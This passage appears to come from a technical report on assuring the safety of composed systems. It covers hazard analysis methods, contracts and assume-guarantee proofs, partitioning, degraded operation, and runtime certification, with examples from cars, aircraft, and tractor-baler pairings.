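| UNDERSEA, an unmanned underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

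In one DeltaIoT scenario, the hazard arises because the system fails to adapt. Interference weakens the network, and the managing system looks for a better configuration. No configuration satisfies all of its conflicting goals, so the planner produces no plan. The network stays as it is, some sensors cannot transmit, and security staff never learn of an incident.

These results show that analysts can apply the method to several kinds of system. Diemert and Weber did not compare it with ordinary STPA, so the results do not show that it finds more hazards. They also did not test whether different analysts would reach the same results. Their counts are incomplete because they recorded only one or two scenarios, out of a very large number, for each unsafe command.

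With STPA, analysts must also work out for themselves what a sequence of commands would do. The guide phrases might prompt an analyst to ask what happens if a controller switches from configuration A to B too soon, but finding that repeated switching doubles the error each cycle, as in the earlier example, requires a calculation or simulation.

### Searching for accidents in simulation

Simulation is especially useful for systems of systems, where the consequences of one mistake depend on what many other participants are doing. If a reconnaissance aircraft mistakes a civilian car for a tank, the danger depends on which other units receive the report, what their orders are and whether anyone checks the sighting. In *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006) used a military case of this kind to explore whether software could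 extract the causes of accidents from simulations.

In the method that grew out of this work, engineers first model each participant as an agent with its own goals and rules. They list the accidents that concern them, such as collisions, and the deviations that might occur, such as a lost radio link or a late response. They then simulate different combinations of deviations. One run should contain no deviations, because normal behaviour alone may cause an accident.

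Running every combination is rarely possible. Twenty deviations, each present or absent, give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. The engineers therefore estimate the probability of each deviation and skip combinations that fall below a threshold, which the York researchers set at 10⁻⁷ per year of operation, following practice in the nuclear industry. Suppose a run represents one year and each deviation has an independent probability of 10⁻³. Two deviations together have a probability of about 10⁻⁶ and stay in, while three have about 10⁻⁹ and drop out. That leaves

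1 + 20 + 190 = 211

runs. But if one storm can cause three of the deviations, their combined probability may be far higher than 10⁻⁹, and the engineers would have excluded a realistic case.

A learning algorithm then searches the results for rules that connect deviations to accidents. It might find that two aircraft collide whenever one loses its radio. The rule does not explain how the collision happens, so engineers use a tracing tool to work backwards through the record of a single run. For the civilian car, the trace might lead from the attack to a plan, then to a report of an enemy vehicle, and finally to the original mistake.

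Bouarfa et al. (2013) used agents to simulate airport operations and found rare emergent behaviour that, in their view, more traditional simulation could not have revealed. *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation* (Ireland, Innes and colleagues, 2023) combines simulation with STPA to look for accidents that result from false assumptions about a system's surroundings. It is a proof of concept that uses a simple car door lock as its example.

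A simulation can reveal only hazards that the modelled agents and surroundings can produce, and the chosen runs may miss some of those. Even the model fitted to the cruise-controlled cars underestimated how much the last car slowed on the road. Engineers may also trust a detailed animation too much, or stop looking for explanations of an accident after finding the first plausible one.

An inaccurate model can still be useful for finding hazards. If it reveals ten possible accidents and nine turn out to be unrealistic, the tenth may justify the effort. Using a simulation as evidence that a system is safe requires much more confidence in the model, because engineers are then relying on the absence of accidents in the simulation.

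### Testing settings in combination

Combinatorial testing is a less laborious way to look for interactions in an actual system. Engineers choose the factors that might matter, give each a few values, and pick a number of factors, such as two. They then select tests that cover every combination of values for any set of that many factors. Suppose an automatic brake may behave differently depending on the distance to the car ahead, the road and the state of the sensor. If each factor has two values, there are eight combinations of all three, but four tests can cover every pair of values from different factors.

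| Test | Distance | Road | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long | Dry | Clean |
| 2 | Long | Wet | Dirty |
| 3 | Short | Dry | Dirty |
| 4 | Short | Wet | Clean |

Test 2 will reveal a brake failure that occurs whenever the road is wet and the sensor dirty, but none of the four tests will reveal one that occurs only when the distance is also short. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with two values each have 1,024 combinations, yet six well-chosen tests cover every pair of values.

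This approach is promising because most known software faults involve few factors. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), examined faults in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. Depending on the product, one or two factors triggered 70 to 97 per cent of the faults, and three or fewer triggered 89 to 99 per cent. No fault needed more than six. People had noticed and diagnosed all of these faults, so the data may underrepresent faults that depend on rarer combinations.

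Learned components may not follow the same pattern. In ordinary software, a fault often lies in a branch of the program that runs only when a few conditions hold. A neural network that recognises pedestrians computes its answer from thousands of pixels together, and a mistake may not depend on any small set of them. Testers can use broader factors such as lighting and clothing, but they have to guess which ones affect the network and where to divide a continuous range. Testing only pairs can also miss hazards. In the experiments on AI agents, some sets of three updates were unsafe even though every pair in them had passed.

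If a system learns in service, existing tests may no longer cover its changed behaviour. Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues propose in *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (2018) that the tests should evolve with the system, competing with it to expose its weaknesses. They also point out that an adaptive system with several goals can behave like a group of agents whose goals conflict. If its designers do not plan how to coordinate those goals, some form of coordination will emerge anyway, and it may not be one they would have chosen.

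### How the methods compare

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on the same collision avoidance system. One researcher had analysed the system with STPA for an earlier paper. A second, with 20 years' experience in industry, then carried out the FMEA from the same documents without reading the earlier results. The two analyses took roughly the same time. The researchers found 22 hazards with STPA and 21 with FMEA. After matching the two lists, they had 30 distinct hazards.

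| | Found only with STPA | Found with both | Found only with FMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct hazards | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Involving interaction between components | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Involving software | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Involving component failure | 6 | 9 | 6 |

(Some hazards fall into more than one category. Sulaman and colleagues put the overlap at 13 because they counted the FMEA's entries, and two of the STPA hazards match two entries each.)

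The study concluded that the two methods delivered similar results, although STPA gave more detailed causes. STPA identified only two more interaction hazards than the other method, five compared with three. Neither analysis identified any human error, which the study suggests may be because the system involves little human input. Each method had only one analyst, so the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst.

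Other comparisons are more favourable to STPA. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), participants using STPA scored 12 per cent higher for effectiveness than those using FMEA and 21 per cent higher than those using fault trees, but took an average of 22 and 28 minutes longer, respectively. In *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (2018), a version of STPA that includes security helped analysts identify more hazards than a method related to FMEA, but could also take longer. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* found STPA preferable to functional hazard analysis, which starts from the ways each of a system's functions could fail.

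Sulaman and colleagues observe that many of the earlier positive reports on STPA came from people involved in developing it. The same caution applies to a result cited in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which recommends the method for advanced AI. In a pilot study at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. According to the published account, which a co-author of the STPA handbook helped write, finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is an impressive result for a modest effort, but it concerns the reliability of an online service, and apparently no second team used another method for comparison.

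On this evidence, STPA is a good way to find interaction hazards, but it does not replace FMEA. STPA alone would have missed eight of the 30 hazards in the collision avoidance system. These studies mostly compare one method's list of hazards with another's. Diemert and Weber note that a better test would compare each list with the hazards that occur over a system's lifetime, but such studies are difficult to conduct.

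### No proof that the list is complete

The overlap between two analyses gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches. In the collision avoidance study, the FMEA covered 19 of the 30 distinct hazards, and the STPA had also found 11 of those 19, or 58 per cent. If STPA found the same share of all the hazards, the total would be

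22 ÷ (11 ÷ 19) = 38,

which leaves eight that neither analyst found. The estimate assumes that the two searches were independent and that every hazard was equally easy to find. In practice, a hazard that is hard to see with one method is often hard to see with the other, so the true number is probably higher.

No hazard analysis can prove that it has found every interaction hazard. Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, observe that there is no deterministic method for finding a system's set of hazards and that engineers do not agree on what a hazard is. Even a computer that checks every state of a model cannot check that the model includes everything in the world that matters. In *Controlling interactions between components*, part of its guidance on assuring autonomous systems, the University of York asks developers to identify how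 interactions could cause unsafe behaviour, but the guidance lists only "To be determined" for ways of demonstrating that they have done so.

A safety case must still claim that its list of hazards is adequate. Developers of a familiar product, such as a conventional car, can support this claim with decades of accident records, but developers of a new kind of system have to rely on the quality of their search and their understanding of the design. If they cannot defend the claim, they may have to simplify the system until they can. In the braking example, they could use a single controller for both the brakes and the engine, so that both would be controlled using the same assumption about whether the car was still braking.

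## When can safety proofs about parts be combined?

Hazard analysis produces constraints, such as the rule that a car's engine must not drive the wheels during automatic braking. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a component obeys a constraint, but the proof usually assumes that other components behave in certain ways. These proofs can be combined only if the components behave as the proofs assume and cannot affect each other in ways the proofs leave out.

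### Contracts

A contract states what a component guarantees when its assumptions hold. Mathematically, it is a pair (*A*, *G*) of sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is a record of how every variable changes over time. A component meets the contract if each of its behaviours in *A* is also in *G*, so the contract allows any behaviour when the assumptions fail.

Suppose a brake controller guarantees full pressure within 0.2 seconds of a command, provided that its supply stays above 11 volts. A new controller that takes 0.15 seconds and needs only 10 volts can replace it, and every proof that relied on the old contract still holds. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the general condition, called refinement:

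*A*(new) ⊇ *A*(old) and *G*(new) ⊆ *G*(old).

The new component must accept every circumstance the old one accepted, and its guarantee must rule out everything the old guarantee ruled out. (The formula uses a standard form in which *G* also includes every behaviour that breaks the assumptions.) The controller in the earlier brake update example, which takes 0.3 seconds, fails this test. A tool can detect this failure without knowing which other parts rely on the brakes.

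Contracts can also show what a missing part must do. The quotient of two contracts, which *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026) uses for delegating work, is the least demanding contract that the missing part can meet for the whole system to work. In the hospital example, a warning had to reach a nurse within 30 seconds. If the patient monitor is guaranteed to take at most 20 seconds, the quotient requires the paging system to finish within 30 − *a* seconds, where *a* is the time the monitor actually took. If the paging system has no access to *a*, it must always finish within 10 seconds.

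### Circular assumptions

Write ⟨*P*⟩ *X* ⟨*Q*⟩ for the claim that if component *X* is part of a system in which *P* holds, then *Q* holds too. The basic assume-guarantee rule is:

from ⟨*P*₂⟩ *X*₁ ⟨*P*₁⟩ and ⟨*P*₁⟩ *X*₂ ⟨*P*₂⟩,

conclude ⟨true⟩ *X*₁‖*X*₂ ⟨*P*₁ ∧ *P*₂⟩.

If *X*₁ guarantees *P*₁ assuming *P*₂, and *X*₂ guarantees *P*₂ assuming *P*₁, it does not follow that the two together guarantee both properties with no assumptions left over. Engineers therefore cannot rely on this inference to verify each component without examining the other.

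*Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) shows this with two tiny programs. One repeatedly copies the variable *d* into *c*, and the other repeatedly copies *c* into *d*. Both variables start at 0.

| Property of each variable | Does each program guarantee it, assuming the other does? | Is it true of the two together? |
|---|---|---|
| It always equals 0 | Yes | Yes |
| It eventually equals 1 | Yes | No, because both stay at 0 forever |

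The argument has the same form in both rows, but its conclusion is false in the second. In the first row, a program's variable must always equal 0, so the program breaks its guarantee at the moment the variable takes another value. The first program to fail would have to do so while the other was still keeping its guarantee, which neither program can do. In the second row, the variable must eventually equal 1, and a program can break that guarantee by never changing the variable, so there is no first moment of failure. Computer scientists call a property of the "always" kind a safety property, whether or not it has anything to do with harm.

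One repair is to remove the circle by finding an intermediate property *I* such that *X*₁ guarantees *I* without relying on *X*₂, and *X*₂ relies only on *I*. But some systems are circular by design. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a communication system for safety-critical computers. To synchronise their clocks, its computers need to know which of them are working, but they need synchronised clocks to find that out.

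This circle is harmless because each round of clock synchronisation relies on the membership list from the round before, which relies on the clocks from the round before that. The computer scientist Ken McMillan turned this observation into a sound rule. Engineers show that if *P*₂ has held up to time *t*, then *P*₁ holds at time *t* + 1, and the same with *P*₁ and *P*₂ exchanged. If both properties also hold at the start, they hold forever by induction. Rushby confirmed the rule with PVS, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

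Abadi and Lamport use a similar repair, in which a component's guarantee must last at least one step longer than its assumption. If "eventually equals 1" is changed to "equals 1 within five seconds", the copying program can no longer offer such a guarantee. Just before the deadline, *d* may still be 0 without having violated its own guarantee, so the program can only copy a 0. The stricter rule therefore exposes the flaw before anyone combines the proofs.

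McMillan's rule is incomplete, meaning it cannot prove every correct system correct. This is tolerable for certification because it creates extra work for engineers, whereas an unsound rule could lead them to approve a dangerous system.

### Keeping components from corrupting one another

Rushby gives two reasons why even sound proofs of this kind do not apply directly to certification. The proofs assume that components cannot corrupt one another, and they omit interactions through the plant (the physical system being controlled), such as those between a jet engine and its thrust reverser.

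Partitioning deals with corruption. According to the FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), robust partitioning means that no software partition can:

- contaminate the code, data, inputs or outputs of another partition;
- use more than its share of common resources, including processor time;
- harm another partition when hardware that only it uses breaks down.

The mechanism that separates components has to sit outside them, since nobody can rely on a faulty program not to interfere with the others. This makes the mechanism critical. The FAA says that partitioning software should meet at least the highest assurance level of any software it separates, so a manufacturer that puts one flight-critical program on a computer with nine unimportant ones needs partitioning software assured to the flight-critical level.

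Isolation is harder on processors with several cores, which run programs at the same time. Even programs that exchange no data can compete for memory and for the connections between cores, so each may take much longer than it would alone. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) models a Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer with four cores. Each core has a private cache, a small store of recently used data, and the cores also share a cache. Whenever the shared cache drops an item, the private caches have to drop it too, so one core can cause another to lose data from its private cache.

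Their remedy is to measure how much the programs in each pair slow each other down and to prevent the worst pairs from running together. This sacrifices some of the speed that people buy such processors for. Suppose two programs each take 40 milliseconds alone and normally 60 when they run side by side. Running them in turn takes 80 milliseconds, a third longer. But if engineers can prove only that the programs finish within 120 milliseconds side by side, they have to reserve 120, so running them in turn is faster. How much speed isolation sacrifices therefore depends partly on how well engineers can predict interference, which is still difficult. The machine-learning model that Khelassi and colleagues trained to predict slowdowns was 72 per cent accurate.

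Partitioning also restricts adaptation. The FAA's guidance is written for programs that stay on the cores the manufacturer assigned them to, and it does not cover operating systems that move programs between cores in service. An applicant may be able to justify switching among prequalified configurations, which resembles Diemert and Weber's Type I.

### Including the physical system

Partitioning has no effect on interactions through the plant, so engineers have to put the plant into the proof. Take the car from the previous section, whose brake and engine controllers exchange no signals. The brake controller's contract might guarantee that the car slows by 8 m/s². If the contracts mention only signals, nothing connects this guarantee to the engine. Now add a simple equation for the car:

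deceleration = braking effect − engine effect.

The guarantee of 8 m/s² now requires the assumption that the engine effect is zero. The engine controller cannot meet this assumption, because it restores power when the camera loses sight of the obstacle. The engine effect is then 2 m/s², which reduces the deceleration to 6 m/s², so the proof correctly fails.

Rushby expects most models of real machines to be hybrid systems, which combine the discrete steps of software with differential equations for continuous quantities such as speed and temperature. In 2007 he thought methods for analysing hybrid systems made this kind of proof feasible, but that certification would need further work. Somebody also has to show that the model matches the real machine.

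A reasonable model can still be wrong. An engineer could have used the model that Gunter and colleagues fitted to the cruise-controlled cars to write a mathematically correct proof that the last car's cruise control would stay engaged, but on the road it disengaged.

### Degraded operation

Engineers usually verify that a system works when its parts work. Certification must also cover what happens when parts have failed, so *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) divides contracts into normal and abnormal guarantees. A failed component may still guarantee something because some of its parts survive. For example, if an engine's control software fails, a mechanical backup may still be able to shut the engine down.

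The difficulty is that ten components with three modes each have 59,049 combinations, as calculated earlier, and that degradation can cascade.

Rushby's solution is to rank guarantees and faults by level, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse conditions. For every level *i*, engineers must show the following:

A component delivers a guarantee of level *i* or better if its own faults are no worse than level *i* and every component it interacts with also delivers a guarantee of level *i* or better.

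A chain of three aircraft systems can illustrate the rule. The autopilot uses airspeed from the air data system, and the landing system relies on the autopilot. The figures are invented.

| System | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air data | Airspeed correct within 2 knots | Correct within 10 knots | Correct within 10 knots or marked as unavailable |
| Autopilot | Holds speed within 5 knots | Holds speed within 15 knots | Holds speed within 15 knots or disconnects with a warning |
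| Landing | Lands the aircraft | At least flies the approach, possibly leaving the landing to the pilots | At least returns control to the pilots with a warning |

Suppose ice on a sensor causes a level 1 fault in the air data system, which now delivers airspeed correct within 10 knots. The autopilot has no fault of its own but receives a level 1 guarantee, so by the rule it must hold speed within 15 knots. The landing system must then at least fly the approach. In a chain of any length, no guarantee can fall to a worse level than that of the worst fault.

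Now suppose the autopilot disconnects whenever the airspeed might be wrong by more than 5 knots. It receives level 1 and delivers level 2 with no fault of its own, which breaks the rule. The engineers could give it another source of airspeed, or they could classify an error of 10 knots as level 2. Reclassifying the error would satisfy the rule but also put on record that a single iced sensor can disconnect the autopilot.

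For ten components and three levels, engineers must prove 10 × 3 = 30 statements instead of examining 59,049 combinations. Each statement may be difficult to prove, but it concerns only one component and its neighbours.

The saving depends on ranking all failures in a single order, so that a guarantee at one level includes everything promised at the levels below it. This isn't always possible. For example, the health scale of G-VATL's fuel computers ranked faults the wrong way round for the pumps, which depended more on commands than on fuel readings.

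The rule also affects design. Rushby recommends that no component let another control its progress. If a programmer makes a sender wait for the receiver to acknowledge each message, hoping to make the system more reliable, a failed receiver will leave the sender waiting forever, so one failure causes another. The sender should instead write its data and carry on, and the receiver should be able to cope when nothing new arrives.

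### A vehicle joins a group

The rules so far apply to a fixed set of components. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) proves a result for groups whose members can join and leave. A control barrier function *h* measures how far a system is from safety, and is zero or less in a safe state and positive in an unsafe one. The system must always have an action available that keeps it safe or, if it is unsafe, reduces *h*.

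The obvious way to extend this to a line of vehicles is to make every vehicle reduce its own *h* at every step, but that is too strict. If one car is too close to the car ahead, the best solution may be for the car ahead to exceed its speed limit for a moment. Ohnemus and colleagues therefore give each vehicle *i* an allowance *β*ᵢ:

change in *h*ᵢ ≤ −*d*ᵢ + *β*ᵢ, where *β*₁ + *β*₂ + … ≤ 0.

Here *d*ᵢ is a required decrease, which is positive whenever vehicle *i* is unsafe. Suppose the front car is safe (*h* = 0) and the car behind is much too close (*h* = 4, *d* = 1). The front car receives an allowance of 1 and speeds up, so its *h* rises to 1. The car behind has an allowance of −1, so its *h* must fall by at least 2, to 2 or less. The total drops from 4 to 3 or less. Because the allowances never add up to more than zero, the total keeps falling until every vehicle is safe.

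When a vehicle asks to join, the software recalculates the barrier functions of the affected vehicles and predicts how the whole group will move over a fixed number of steps. It then makes two checks.

1. The violations that remain at the end of the prediction, added over all vehicles, must not exceed a limit *γ*, within which the group can always recover.
2. No vehicle's predicted violation may exceed the temporary tolerance set for that vehicle.

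If both checks pass, the vehicle may join, and the theorem guarantees that the group will return to a safe state without exceeding the tolerances on the way. The vehicles may still stray from their proper distance before then, so somebody has to choose tolerances that rule out a collision.

The first check limits the sum of the vehicles' remaining violations, whereas the separate approvals in the hospital example did not limit a total. Suppose *γ* is 1 and the four vehicles have remaining violations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The total is 0.9, so the newcomer may join. If each vehicle were instead limited to a quarter of *γ*, the vehicles would not need to add up their figures, but the fourth would exceed 0.25 and the group would have to reject a safe request.

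Ohnemus and colleagues tested the controller on miniature race cars. Three cars drove around a track in a line, with deliberately bad controllers that tried to reach 1.5 metres per second although the limit was 0.9. The safety software corrected their commands. A fourth car then approached fast from behind and joined shortly before it would have hit the line. Later the leading car left, drove up from behind and rejoined in the same way. Both times the cars temporarily broke their distance and speed limits, then recovered.

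However, the team switched off the two checks and admitted every request to create extreme situations. Both checks would have passed, but the team also did not enforce one of the guarantee's conditions, that the region from which the group can recover lies within the tolerances. The cars also relied on central solvers instead of sharing the calculation among themselves. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the controller can recover from a dangerous approach, but not that the admission procedure rejects the right vehicles. The theorem assumes a perfect model of the vehicles and covers only members that influence one another's motion, not members that share a constraint, such as machines with a limit on their combined power use.

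### Connecting systems that exchange messages

*Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* (Barbanera, 2026) considers software systems whose components send messages through queues. To connect two systems, an engineer picks one component in each and turns it into a gateway that forwards some messages to the other system and otherwise works as before. In Barbanera's example, a household robot with a simple humidifier uses another system's better humidifier instead and continues its other tasks.

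"Safe" here means that the combined system keeps certain communication properties. One is freedom from deadlock, in which every component waits for a message and all the queues are empty. Another is that no component gets stuck because the messages waiting for it are ones it cannot accept. A third is progress, which means that the system can always take another step unless every component has finished. Each of these carries over to the combined system under three conditions:

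- The property holds for each system separately and for a small model of how the gateways exchange messages.
- Neither chosen component is ever in a state where it could either send or receive.
- Whenever a chosen component can do something that does not involve forwarding, that is the only thing it can do.

Barbanera gives examples of what goes wrong without the last condition. For example, a gateway might have a choice between waiting for a message to forward and sending one of its own. If it sends its own and moves on, no component ever reads the other message when it arrives, although each system on its own always emptied its queues.

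The guarantee that no component waits forever does not carry over to the combined system. One component may wait forever while the others continue, which does not count as deadlock but could be dangerous if that component controlled the brakes. The theorem also does not cover how long messages take or how the machines affect their surroundings.

### The assumptions nobody wrote down

The main objection to all these methods is that a proof covers only the properties and assumptions someone has stated. Rushby's example is again Concorde's tyres. Their normal interfaces with the aircraft were mechanical, through the wheels and the runway, and thermal, because hot tyres retract into the body after take-off. Engineers could have written excellent contracts for both interfaces without mentioning the fuel tanks.

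Rushby finds this argument compelling and concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible. He defends a narrower form, in which engineers certify each piece of software for a given aircraft, with all its physical hazards, and replace only the other software with assumptions. In *Compositional Assurance*, he adds that engineers need assurance that they have not overlooked an interface or left an unintended one open. Partitioning can close unintended interfaces within a computer. Finding overlooked ones requires hazard analysis, so a proof can only be as complete as that analysis.

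Contracts rest on assumptions, as every safety argument does, but they make those assumptions explicit and checkable. For example, if Boeing had written a contract limiting MCAS to 0.6° of stabilizer movement per activation, the redesigned version, which moved the stabilizer by 2.5°, would have failed the refinement test, regardless of how large anyone thought the change was. Every analysis that relied on the old limit would then have been open to question. Spera's proof that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together does not undermine this argument, because it concerns parts approved with no assumptions about the parts they would be combined with.

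A tool can check whether one contract meets the assumptions of another, but it cannot check whether pilots respond within four seconds, as Boeing assumed. Contracts therefore offer the most protection when software changes and its earlier limits were recorded. They offer less when the assumptions concern people or the physical world, and none against an interaction that nobody has imagined. In an open system, even an ordinary assumption about another component may be impossible to check until that component connects.

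## Can part of certification be done while the system runs?

Some facts needed for a safety argument become available only when the system is in use. The maker of a tractor can't know which baler a farmer will attach to it in five years, but software on the tractor can identify the baler as soon as someone plugs it in. In 2007, Rushby proposed delaying some of the checking until then and called this "just-in-time certification".

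### Checking one configuration instead of all of them

The aircraft computer described earlier divides its time into cycles of 100 milliseconds. If its manufacturer offered 12 optional programs and let each airline install any selection, there would be 2¹² = 4,096 possible configurations, and approving them all in advance would require showing that each one is safe. But each aircraft uses only one configuration at a time. When the computer starts, a loading program could add up the processor time that the installed programs need in each cycle, then check that the total is at most 100 milliseconds and that each program has the memory and data connections it requires. If any check failed, the loading program would not start the installed programs.

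Rushby reasons that if a system had only one configuration, assessors would compare that configuration directly with the requirements. An automated check at load time makes the same comparison, and it also has only one configuration to check.

Only calculations can move to runtime. Rushby sees certification as ultimately a human judgement, and argues that runtime methods should add to the work done before release, not replace it. In the example, people still have to decide that 100 milliseconds is the right limit and that the checks cover everything that matters. The software then applies their judgement to facts they did not have. Certification in the strict sense, as an authority's judgement, therefore still happens before the system runs.

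| Experts settle before release | Software checks once the facts are known |
|---|---|
| Which hazards matter and how much risk is tolerable | Which programs or machines are present |
| Which conditions make each mode of operation safe | Whether those conditions hold now |
| Whether each component describes itself accurately | Whether the descriptions fit together |
| Whether the checking software is trustworthy | Which mode of operation to permit |

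Components that are first connected in service need a way to get information about one another. Rushby proposes that each publish a machine-readable model of what it does and what it needs to operate safely. The model can change, so a component in a degraded mode publishes weaker guarantees than a healthy one. Before release, engineers have to show that each component's published models match its real behaviour.

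Rushby suggests that runtime methods could even be more credible than the same methods at design time. Designers have to anticipate every state the system might reach, whereas a runtime analysis has to cover only the states reachable from the present one, perhaps only in the near future. The narrower scope is an advantage, but it doesn't help if the calculation leaves out a hazard. People in a design review may notice the omission, but a program that works through a fixed list will not.

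### Combining reports that may be false

A faulty component may publish a false model. One defence is to trust only components that experts have certified to report their own condition accurately as they deteriorate. Another is to compare the reports of several redundant components, which Rushby illustrates with sensors that each report an interval instead of a single value. The true value always lies within a healthy sensor's interval, which the sensor can widen when measurement is difficult. Keith Marzullo's method combines the intervals from 2*f* + 1 sensors into one that is correct even if up to *f* of the sensors are faulty.

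Three sensors can therefore tolerate one fault. Suppose they report these airspeeds in knots:

A: [98, 102]

B: [100, 104]

C: [120, 121]

At most one sensor is faulty, so the true speed must lie in at least two of the intervals. The only speeds that do are

[98, 102] ∩ [100, 104] = [100, 102].

C must be the faulty sensor, although its narrow interval made it look the most precise. Averaging the midpoints of the three intervals would have given an incorrect value of 107.5 knots.

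If C had reported [103, 106] instead, it would have overlapped with B between 103 and 104. The true speed could then lie either in that range or between 100 and 102, so the method would return [100, 104], which is less precise but still correct.

The method fails if there are more faults than it allows for. If B also broke and reported [119, 122], B and C would outvote A, and the result would be [120, 121]. A Boeing 777 had a similar problem near Perth, Australia, on 1 August 2005. The unit that supplied its air and motion data restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but the restart software assumed at most one could be faulty. The autopilot responded to essentially random data, and the aircraft made a series of wild excursions. Rushby points out that software could not simply have checked this assumption in flight, because it is not always possible to tell which components are faulty.

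### A tractor and a baler

A conditional safety certificate (ConSert) applies the same idea to whole machines. It is a pre-approved, machine-readable set of guarantees, each tied to demands that software checks at runtime. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) explains ConSerts using a tractor from one manufacturer and a round baler from another. A function called tractor implement management (TIM) lets the baler control the tractor's speed and steering, so the tractor can follow a row of cut hay and stop when a bale is full.

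The baler's manufacturer knows the format of the messages but not how dependably a given tractor will respond to them. Assessing every pair would be laborious, since 40 tractor models and 60 baler models would make 2,400 pairs, and each new tractor model would add 60 more. With ConSerts, the manufacturers would need 100 certificates, and a new tractor model would add one.

The baler's engineers begin with a hazard analysis of the whole task, including the tractor's part. One hazard is that the tractor starts moving by itself while somebody is standing nearby. ISO 25119, the standard for safety-related electronics in farm machinery, grades how dependable a safety function must be, from level a to e, the most demanding. In *WAP*'s example, preventing an unexpected start requires level d near housing, where bystanders might be present for 1 to 10 per cent of the operating time. Elsewhere, with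 bystanders present for 0.1 to 1 per cent of the time, level c is enough.

The engineers then define several operating modes and work out the requirements for each. The three modes below follow the paper's example, but the half-second response time and the details of the tractor are invented.

| Mode | What the baler may do | Demands on the tractor | Evidence checked at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
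| Full | Control speed and steering, and restart the tractor from standstill | Protection against unexpected starts at level d, and response to a stop command within 0.5 seconds | None |
| Remote areas | The same, but only away from housing | The same protection at level c, and response within 0.5 seconds | The tractor's position is in an area mapped as remote |
| Basic | No automatic steering or restarts | None | None |

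Safety experts or an authorised body examine the argument for each mode. The manufacturer has to convince them that each guarantee holds whenever its demands are met, just as with the contracts in the previous section. It then installs the approved ConSert in the baler as a set of simple conditions:

full = *d* and *t*

remote areas = *c* and *t* and *r*

basic = always

Here *d* and *c* mean that the tractor provides at least that level of protection, *t* means that it responds in time, and *r* means that it is in a remote area.

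The tractor has its own ConSert. Suppose it guarantees level d while both of its wheel-speed sensors work and level c if only one does, with a response time of 0.4 seconds in either case. The farmer couples the machines, and they exchange their guarantees and demands. The evaluation starts with machines that depend on no others, in this case the tractor. Its self-test finds that one sensor has failed, so it offers level c, which rules out the full mode. The satellite position shows a remote field, so the baler selects the mode for remote areas, the best one available. If the farmer moves to a field beside a village, *r* becomes false and only the basic mode remains. Once someone repairs the sensor, the full mode becomes available in both fields.

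The same process works with more machines. The baler in *WAP* can also use a scanner that measures the row of hay from the front of the tractor. The baler's ConSert would then include demands on the scanner, which might depend on another device. Each manufacturer has to consider only the machines that its own product relies on directly.

In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider and colleagues see better performance as a key benefit of such checks. Without them, the baler's manufacturer would have to plan for the worst case and require level d everywhere. But the evidence has to be dependable. An old map might show empty land where there is now a playground. *WAP* acknowledges that the location check must itself be safe, and assumes that engineers can achieve this.

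### How the industry approves pairings

When *WAP* first appeared, TIM applications on the market worked only with pairs of machines that their manufacturers had analysed together. The industry has since adopted a common test run by the Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), whose *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)* describes the process. Each product has to pass a conformance test, which AEF says five independent laboratories can carry out. The manufacturer then installs a digital certificate in the machine. When a tractor and an implement first connect, they verify each other's certificates and exchange a shared key. They check the key again at every later start, and TIM works only if the check succeeds.

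AEF completed the test procedures in 2019. Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* (2020) reports that SDF was the first company to have a tractor certified, Krone was the first to have an implement certified, and Kubota then had both certified. The certified balers could stop the tractor when a bale was complete, open the tailgate and vary the working speed. Legislation still restricted setting the tractor in motion again, the function that needs the strongest guarantee in the ConSert example. profi's *Krone round balers control tractor* reports that Krone's balers can communicate with every TIM-certified brand of tractor. AEF has since released a second generation of its guideline (*What's new?*).

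The AEF scheme shows that machines from different companies can check one another's approval in the field. It is simpler than a ConSert, because the check that AEF describes confirms that the certificates are genuine but does not compare safety levels. It has two possible results: the machines may use TIM together, or they may not. A ConSert could also take account of a failed sensor or a nearby village, but the manufacturers would have to agree on much more. For example, the general part of the ISO (2023) standard does not set the required levels for particular applications. Unless a standard for that type of machine sets them, each manufacturer chooses its own, so two companies could assign different levels to the same hazard.

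### Known partners, strangers and moving vehicles

Farm machinery is a closed ecosystem. The machines all follow the same rules, and manufacturers know in advance how the machines may work together, though not which two will be used together, so engineers can write the demands beforehand.

In an open ecosystem, machines may cooperate in ways that nobody has analysed. Suppose a delivery drone tries to land on a moving harvester to drop off a spare part. Neither machine has a guarantee or demand about landing, so their ConSerts have nothing to evaluate. The machines would have to work out the hazards themselves. Schneider and colleagues describe early research on estimating risk at runtime, partly with machine learning. They say it is an open question whether engineers can find safeguards for such models as effective as those for conventional software.

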